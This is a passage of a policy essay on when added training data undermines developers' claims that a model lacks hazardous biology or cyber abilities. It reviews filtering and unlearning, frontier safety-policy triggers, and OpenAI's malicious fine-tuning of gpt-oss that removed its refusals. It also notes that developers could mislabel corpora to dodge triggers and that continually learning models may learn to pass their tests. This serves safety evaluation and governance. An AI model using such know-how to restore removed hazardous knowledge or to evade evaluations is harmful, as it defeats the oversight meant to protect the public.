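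The screen would also inherit the framework's central assumption that data mostly enable abilities closely related to the information they contain. Bloomfield and colleagues say this needs testing. They note that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, although the framework treats laboratory measurements as the more dangerous kind of data. The non-viral mutation experiments are a more direct problem. They would all be BDL-0, yet they raised the filtered protein model's average score on viral mutations by 0.073, so the screen would wrongly clear them for any claim with a smaller margin.

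The levels also leave out most of the data that language model developers add. They cover only newly created pathogen data, so published papers and existing databases would pass regardless of their content. The levels don't yet specify quantities, so a grade doesn't show how much hazardous data a developer is adding. Bloomfield and colleagues list quantities among the details for the board to settle.

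Screening can also raise false alarms. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post, suggests that the levels might have restricted much of the early research data on the coronavirus, including data on how its mutations affected binding to human cells. Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate this and would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a major outbreak.

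### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that its language model lacks hazardous biology knowledge because the model's original pretraining left out hazardous biology. The developer now wants to continue pretraining on a biology corpus of 52.6 billion tokens, the size of TheBioCollection. Assume for illustration that 0.5% of the corpus is relevant to the claim, since nobody has measured the real share in TheBioCollection.

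The relevant text comes to 263 million tokens. The developer uses a classifier to find and remove 95% of it, about 250 million tokens. About 13 million relevant tokens remain, or one token in every 4,000.

That residue looks tiny, so the developer compares it with amounts that researchers have tested. For example, Glarou and Jaggi trained models from scratch on web text after removing the documents most related to medicine, then counted how many tokens of medical papers the models needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. They also trained some models to get worse at the removed documents at regular intervals during pretraining, which made the knowledge harder to restore.

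| Published dose | Model | Result | The 13 million tokens compared with the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15,000 tokens of biology (five passages, three times each) | Unlearned model with 7 billion weights, Dang and colleagues | WMDP biology score rose from 26.8% to 59.0% | About 860 times as large |
| 100,000 tokens of medical papers | Filtered model with 1 billion weights, Glarou and Jaggi | Matched the unfiltered model's medical loss | About 130 times as large |
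| 2.09 million tokens of medical papers | The same size, with filtering and active suppression, Glarou and Jaggi | Matched the unfiltered model's medical loss | About 6 times as large |
| 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers | Filtered model with 6.9 billion weights, O'Brien and colleagues | Slow relearning, with conflicting accounts of how complete it was | About 1/23 as large |

The first row doesn't apply to this developer because its model never learned the material, but it would if the developer had used unlearning. In the other rows, one dose that restored a filtered subject is far smaller than the residue, and another that may not have done so is far larger. To get the residue under 100,000 tokens, the classifier would have to catch 99.96% of the relevant text. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% in their test, which would leave about 5 million tokens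 here.

None of this shows that the claim would fail. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models only on medical papers, at the learning rate that worked fastest, and part of the quick recovery may come from the models adjusting to the style of journal articles. In the hypothetical run, only one token in 4,000 is relevant, and training on the others may partly undo what the model learned. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier approved some documents despite their flagged terms. Those documents came to roughly 2 billion tokens, if they were of average length, and barely changed the model's knowledge of hazardous biology.

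The content of the 13 million remaining tokens matters more than their number. In Quirke and colleagues' experiment, a tenth of the training text was also 13 million tokens. Removing the most influential tenth raised the loss on the hazardous biology questions by a large amount, about 20 times as much as removing a random tenth, which had almost no effect.

Classifiers tend to miss documents unlike the ones they were trained on, so the missed tenth isn't a random sample. If this classifier missed a whole subfield, most of the 13 million tokens could come from it. The hazard-related papers in *Deep Ignorance* average about 6,200 tokens, so 13 million tokens is around 2,100 papers. Spread evenly over a hundred subjects, that would be 21 papers on each.

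The 95% recall figure is also uncertain. The developer could check it by having experts read a random sample of the documents the classifier passed. If relevant documents are as rare as relevant tokens, a sample of 10,000 documents would take a great deal of reading and contain only two or three relevant ones, too few to distinguish a recall of 95% from 90%. If recall on the real corpus were 80%, the residue would be 53 million tokens.

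The count may also leave out part of the training data. Seo and colleagues exclude scientific literature from their 52.6 billion tokens, but they also trained their model on 54 billion tokens of it. A developer who screened only the 52.6 billion tokens would miss more than half of the biology text used in training. If 0.5% of the literature were also relevant, it would add 270 million relevant tokens, and the share is probably higher in papers than in database records.

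The classifier's precision affects the developer's workload. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless text, it flags 523 million harmless tokens along with the 250 million relevant ones, so about two-thirds of what it removes would be useful biology text.

### Which changes a developer can clear in advance

A developer can approve a data change before training if an already tested model sets a ceiling on the hazardous knowledge the changed model could have. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full WMDP biology test. If a claim about one of their filtered models fails only at 70%, restoring the text that the filter removed, in its original proportions, should leave the model well below that threshold. For this argument to hold, the tested model must be the same size as the changed model and trained on the same data or more, and the margin must be large enough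 to cover any knowledge the testers failed to elicit. The argument does not cover a corpus with a higher concentration of biology than the tested model's training data.

Adding text far from the subject of the claim is also fairly safe if the model never learned the subject, as with WikiText and the filtered models. If the model learned the subject and then lost it through unlearning, the developer shouldn't approve any added data based on its topic alone.

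When the new data come from the same field as the claim, topic labels, classifier counts and risk grades can show that a corpus contains a lot of relevant material, or material of a dangerous type. They can't show that the rest is harmless, because the smallest amounts known to matter are below what any of them can reliably detect. A positive result from a pilot run is the most convincing warning a developer can get before the main run.

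The remaining cases can't be settled without a trained model. They include harmless data from a neighbouring field when the claim is about a skill, almost any security text when the claim is about cyberattacks, and any addition relevant to the research judgment that Anthropic's newest models are said to lack. Attribution and reference texts need something to measure, such as a question with a known answer, and nobody has published one for research judgment.

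Training on the new data and then testing the model is often cheaper than screening the data carefully first. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining runs, continuing a 6.9-billion-weight model on 52.6 billion tokens would take about 1,500 processor-hours, or roughly $6,000 at $4 an hour. Having experts read 10,000 documents would probably cost more and give a less conclusive answer. For a frontier model, the main run is too expensive to throw away, so a developer has good reason to screen the data first and still test the finished model.

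## When a data change should reopen the claim

Screening and retesting only help if something prompts the developer to do them. Company safety frameworks and some laws set rules for when a developer must evaluate a model again. Most of these rules depend on how much compute the developer has added, how much the model has improved, or how much time has passed, and hardly any depend on the subject of the new training data.

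### What prompts a new evaluation today

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects excerpts from twelve AI companies' safety policies as of December 2025, along with related rules from the European Union and California. Nine of the companies state when or how often they evaluate their models. Some excerpts are already out of date. Anthropic's current rules are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so its evaluation triggers may change too.

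| Framework | Change that prompts an evaluation | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | 4 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public release of a model significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has analysed | A risk report every three to six months |
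| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold for which OpenAI has not yet documented safeguards | – |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | – |
| Naver | A sixfold increase in performance | Three months |
| Microsoft | Frontier-level results on a first round of tests | Six months |
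| Amazon | A major update that could meaningfully improve capabilities | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to think that the justification for accepting the risks no longer holds | Six months, for a company's most capable models |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Three months by default, for summaries of risks from internal use |

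Effective compute is the compute used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses three times the compute with methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

None of these rules mentions the composition of the training data, though some could catch a change in it indirectly. Google DeepMind's is probably the most useful, because the company may run automated benchmarks whenever it finishes a pretraining or post-training run, whatever the run's size. But those benchmarks can catch the change only if they cover the subject of the new data. OpenAI's examples include incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A developer has to measure the increase to know that this rule applies, so the rule is of little help in deciding whether to measure.

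The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows companies to treat a data change as a reason to reassess a model's safety. Companies that sign it must run lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life. The Code's examples of such points include time, training compute, stage of development and user access, but a company could add data composition. Companies also have to update their report on a model when its safety justification has been "materially undermined". If a company justified a model's safety by pointing to filtered pretraining data, training that model on the removed data should meet that condition.

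Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU Code and the California law, OpenAI records why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Training on more than a stated amount of biology text would be a good condition to list. According to the trade site Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also commits to considering at least every six months whether its model reports need updating, and to updating them after material changes in capability.

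California's clause on substantial modification doesn't specify what makes a modification substantial. A developer could reasonably argue that training on a few billion extra tokens is a tiny modification, and an outside critic could reasonably argue that it is substantial if those tokens were all virology.

### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the frontier, is the clearest example of a rule about data composition. A developer that adopts it may rely on inexpensive tests as long as its models meet three conditions. Their general benchmark scores must be below those of the best models of early 2024, their scores on tests related to dangerous capabilities must be well below those of frontier models and human experts, and they must be "not specially trained on chemical or biological data". METR gives biological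 sequences as an example of such data, and elsewhere in the template judges special training by comparison with a typical large language model.

The third condition is necessary because added domain data can lower a model's general scores while improving its abilities in that domain. Foundation-Sec-8B, for example, got slightly worse at general knowledge as it improved at security. A developer who looked only at general scores would conclude that the model had moved further below the threshold.

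If any of the three conditions fails, the developer takes stricter measures, including a full evaluation. In this evaluation, testers try to show that the model can't do tasks the dangerous capability requires, even after fine-tuning and with the best tools. The developer repeats the evaluation for any model trained with at least 4 times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months.

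The data condition has gaps. It covers chemistry and biology but not security text, so a model like Foundation-Sec-8B would leave the low-risk track only if it scored too high on the benchmarks. It also applies only once. After a developer has moved to the stricter measures, the rule for repeating the full evaluation depends on compute and time, so a second large addition of biology text would not trigger it. METR's list of triggers for the first full evaluation also omits the data condition, although the rest of the template makes the intention clear. The template is an undated draft with blanks for the thresholds, and METR says that its section on stricter measures may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

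METR's template also has developers write a safety case before scaling up a leading model, stating how much further scaling would be safe. This is a form of screening, but the limit is an amount of compute. A developer could add a limit for each sensitive field, such as "up to 100 million further tokens of virology".

### Why compute rules miss a change of subject

The fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* show that training on hazard-related material can add very little compute. The 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers equaled 0.055% of the 550 billion tokens in the original run, so total compute grew by a factor of 1.00055 if each token takes the same compute to train on. To reach a factor of 4, a developer would have to add 1,650 billion tokens, about 5,400 times as many.

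A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A rule that triggered at 1% of a 550-billion-token run would still allow 5.5 billion tokens, which is more than the security corpus used to train Foundation-Sec-8B. It would also trigger on every routine extension of pretraining with ordinary web text.

Time limits catch changes in data composition, but possibly months late. A developer with eight processors could finish a run the size of Foundation-Sec-8B's in under a day. If the last evaluation was a week earlier, the new model could be in use for almost six months before the next one. That delay may be tolerable for a model that the developer can withdraw, but thousands of people would already have copies of an open-weight model by the time it was evaluated.

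A compute rule could work better if developers measured effective compute separately for each field. Rathi and Radford's document filter left their largest model about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. If a developer restored all of that knowledge, the model's effective compute in medicine would rise about 30-fold, far above a fourfold limit, even though total compute had hardly changed. Anthropic's old rule could almost be read this way, since it defined the fourfold increase as better performance on automated tests in "risk-relevant domains". But the developer would need a curve relating compute to ability in each field, and can't draw one from a test on which smaller models all score near chance.

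### Testing again after every change in composition

The simplest response is to retest a model whenever the mix of its training data changes. This directly addresses the premise that the model in use is the model tested, and it doesn't require predicting what the new data will do. It would catch effects that few people would have predicted, such as the return of unlearned biology knowledge after training on a handful of security passages. For small models, retesting takes fewer resources than careful screening.

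In practice, "every change" is hard to define. Each new web crawl alters the mix slightly, so a developer would have to set a minimum size for changes that count. But the smallest amounts of data known to matter are too small for a classifier to find reliably in a large corpus.

Full evaluations are also slow. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had experts write laboratory protocols that were not available online and recruited 12 people with PhDs to set a human baseline. A company can reuse such a test, but studies in which people work with the model need new participants each time. A workable version of the policy would therefore start with a quick automated test after each change and run the full evaluation if the score rose. The EU Code has a similar two-step structure.

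The quick tests have to compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, because small increases can add up. Suppose the company whose virology claim fails at 60% has a model that scores 30%. Each month it adds some medical text, the score rises by 4 points, and the company treats the increase as noise. After eight months the model scores 62%, though no single update looked alarming. Anthropic's old policy used the last fully assessed model as its baseline for this reason.

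A data trigger would also give developers an incentive to avoid setting it off. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that one justification for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy was that the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a capability threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The incentive would be weaker with a data trigger, but a developer who wanted to avoid a month of testing could still describe a biology-heavy corpus as general scientific text. The trigger should therefore depend on a measured count, made with a published classifier and cutoff, rather than on the developer's description.

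The policy is least useful for open-weight models, because the original developer can retest its own later versions but not copies that other people have changed.

### Testing the worst case first

The alternative is to make the model as dangerous as possible before release and test that version. If it stays below the threshold, the released model should also stay below it after later additions, provided that they are no more effective than what the testers tried. In terms of the safety margin, the developer tries to measure A + e + d together, for the largest d that anyone is likely to add.

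Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it applied malicious fine-tuning to a nearly finished version of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

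OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. OpenAI then trained the model to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser. The training data included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, other public question sets, and OpenAI's own expert-written material. OpenAI also had its stronger model o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because gpt-oss trailed experts most at this skill.

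For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice problems where the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal and a web browser, and they blocked every site known to contain solutions.

The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged below the "High" level in its *Preparedness Framework*. In biology, a model reaches that level when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

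| Test | Result for the maliciously fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the other three |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About equal to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Slightly better than before fine-tuning, but within the margin of error, and below o3 |
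| Five simulated networks to break into | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original model never refused these tasks, and the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Its failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

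Wallace and colleagues' fine-tuning test is a much better test of an open-weight model than checking whether it refuses harmful requests. They used an attacker's methods with more skill and money than most attackers have, and later developers can compare their own plans with what was tested. But the test leaves a serious gap in the evidence about later continued pretraining, because it didn't include any. They fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which mostly sharpens abilities that a model already has.

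The omission matters because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues argue that putting biology data back may not bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model with similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology data in this way. This is weak support, because the comparison concerns halving ordinary biology text, which is very different from removing all the hazardous papers, and the two models surely differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that restoring the filtered documents could produce further gains.

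Training a model on text from a field also tends to make later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more effective. If a company continued gpt-oss's pretraining on biology papers, the same malicious fine-tuning might then achieve more than it did in OpenAI's test. Nobody has run this experiment on gpt-oss, so the size of any gain is unknown, but the possibility means that the reported scores are not an upper limit.

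Being below o3 is reassuring only if o3 is well below the High level, and Wallace and colleagues don't report how far below it is. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. OpenAI also regards any single attempt to draw out a model's full ability as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with it, which is hard to reconcile with using one such attempt as an upper bound.

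Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the competing open models, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. More worryingly, if every developer argues that its model adds only a little to what is already available, a series of small increases could take open models past a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues raise this risk and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

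Testing the worst case also means building a more dangerous model, which the developer has to protect from theft. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned weights and described its training only in general terms.

Despite these problems, worst-case testing is the only policy that can support an inability claim about open weights, and developers can strengthen it. A developer could first continue pretraining on a large corpus from the sensitive field, including the documents it had filtered out, then apply malicious fine-tuning and test the result. For a small model, the extra pretraining would cost only a few thousand dollars. The developer would then publish the type and amount of text, the number of passes, and the final score, so that readers know what range of added data the evidence covers.

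An envelope also makes retesting manageable, since the developer only has to retest after changes that fall outside it. Anthropic suggests something similar in its recommendations for the industry, where one analysis might cover a broad category of models so that each release doesn't need its own. For a capable model, though, the worst case will often be above the threshold. The developer then has no envelope and should not make an inability claim.

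### Matching the retest to the claim

How much testing a data change calls for depends on why the developer thought the model was incapable. There are four common reasons: the model is weak at everything, it has a measured safety margin on a relevant test, the developer filtered the topic out of the pretraining data, or the developer removed it afterward through unlearning.

In the table below, a quick test means a proxy test without guessable questions, plus ordinary exams in the field. A full test means removing refusals, providing the best tools and fine-tuning the model on the field before measuring its ability. The entries are proposals based on the experiments described so far, and no company or regulator has adopted them.

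| Data change | Low general ability | Measured margin | Filtering | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same mix | General benchmarks | Quick test; full test if the margin has shrunk noticeably | Apply the original filter to the new text, then a quick test | Full test |
| Text far from the field | General benchmarks | Quick test | Quick test | Full test, including retraining on some of the removed facts |
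| Harmless text from the same field | Full test, since general scores no longer support the claim | Full test | Quick test for facts, full test for skills | Assume the original model's ability |
| Text on the hazardous topic, or a whole literature that includes it | Full test | Full test | Treat the model as unfiltered, then a full test | Assume the original model's ability |
| Biological sequences or laboratory measurements | New tests of sequence tasks | New tests of sequence tasks | Comparison with an unfiltered model on sequence tasks | Assume the original model's ability and add tests of sequence tasks |

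The unlearning column is the strictest because a small amount of text can undo unlearning. Even text far from the field requires a full test, since the evidence that such text is harmless covers only small amounts of it.

Claims based on filtering need the least testing after training on unrelated text, because a model can't recover from encyclopedia articles what it never learned. A quick test is still sensible, since a corpus that supposedly contains no biology may contain some. The table separates facts from skills for harmless text from the same field because harmless biology data has raised models' skills more than their factual knowledge. Chemistry needs more caution, so a developer should run the full test even for facts.

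The argument that a model lacks hazardous knowledge because its general ability is low fails once someone specialises the model. According to METR's comparison, G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a dangerous level if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that testers have already cleared. This is reasonable for two general models, but much less so if G42's model has been trained on a large amount of biology data and the outside model has not, because the two may have the same benchmark score for different reasons.

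Biological sequences have their own row because the original tests may not measure the abilities this data adds. A language model's WMDP score could stay flat while the model learned to predict the effects of mutations, so the old safety margin would not account for the new ability.

### When another company does the training

The cases so far have involved a single developer that both makes the claim and changes the data. With open-weight models, one organisation often makes the claim and another changes the data, like the company and the hospital in the earlier example. Wallace and colleagues note that training for harmless purposes, such as general science or security work, can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product.

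The legal duties described above mostly don't reach the hospital. California's rule on modified models applies to large frontier developers, and Anthropic, which endorsed the law, notes approvingly that it spares smaller companies unnecessary burdens. A guide by METR explains that the EU's safety requirements generally bind companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Continuing an 8-billion-weight model on 5.1 billion tokens therefore takes

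6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

or about one forty-thousandth of that threshold. This is the same weakness as in the companies' own compute rules, except that here the result is that nobody has a duty to look.

Whatever the law requires, only the hospital can retest the new model, because only it has the new weights and knows what data it added. It shouldn't repeat the original developer's claim as if it still applied. But the hospital may not know what the claim rested on. If the original developer used unlearning to remove virology knowledge, a hospital that has read only that the model "scores near chance on WMDP" can't tell that training on ordinary journals could bring that knowledge back.

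The original developer should therefore publish the basis for the claim with the weights. For a filtered model, this would include the topics filtered and how much further training the developer tested. For an unlearned model, it would include every topic unlearned and the kind of text in the retain set. The developer could also supply a quick test that a hospital without biosecurity experts can run. Neither step requires releasing the removed documents, and the developer should not release them.

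Releasing the weights is also the original developer's last good opportunity to reopen its own claim. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists releasing weights and enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can call for a new evaluation, even if the model itself is the same. After release, the developer can still correct the record. If an outside team showed that a cheap training run restored the filtered knowledge, a signatory of the EU Code would have good reason to think its justification was undermined and to update its report.

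When a company builds a product on a model that someone else hosts, its claim could lapse even if the company changes nothing. Lee and colleagues point out that the model's owner may update it without notice, so the company can't assume that the system it assessed stays the same. They propose a registry of verified safety cases in which oversight bodies could trace changes between versions. For now, the company's best protection is a contract that fixes the model version or requires notice of new training, along with a quick test after each update.

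### Models that keep learning in use

These rules all assume a distinct model before and after each data change. Continual learning, in which a deployed model updates its weights from its interactions with users, would remove that boundary. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from accepted and rejected suggestions. If many of its users are security researchers, it may gradually get better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody chose to add security data. Users who push back against refusals, often for legitimate reasons, may also teach it to refuse less.

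Added domain data could build up quickly. If the assistant has 2,000 conversations a day about software vulnerabilities, averaging 2,500 tokens each, and learns from all of them, it takes in 5 million tokens a day. At that rate, it would reach 305 million tokens, the amount in the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning runs, in about two months. If evaluations were six months apart, the model could take in three times that amount between them.

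One proposed response is a drift bound, which would require a new evaluation if the deployed model moved more than a set distance from the one that testers evaluated. If developers measured that distance by how much the weights had changed, a model could regain unlearned hazardous knowledge after a few small updates and stay well within the bound. A bound on test scores would be safer, backed up by a count of the tokens the model has trained on in each sensitive field.

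The count depends on another of the initiative's four proposals, logging what a model learns after deployment. Logging seems the most useful of the four for inability claims, because it would let a developer apply the same dose limits as for any other data addition. A third proposal, keeping the parts of the model that learn separate from the parts that hold its safety behaviour, might protect refusals. It wouldn't protect an inability claim, since the parts that learn could still pick up hazardous knowledge. The remaining proposal, continuous certification, would give regulators a real-time view of the model's behaviour.

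The initiative also notes that if a model learns from its interactions, continuous testing may make it better at passing the tests. A developer can avoid this by regularly copying the weights and testing the frozen copy. Outside evaluators who can reach the model only through the product can't do that, so they would need access to the copies.

Continual learning is mostly a problem for the future. In January 2026, the initiative judged that it had not arrived at scale for frontier models and was still fairly far off. Current products that remember earlier conversations or look up documents usually do so without changing the weights, and a developer can delete a harmful document from a database far more easily than remove the same knowledge from a model.
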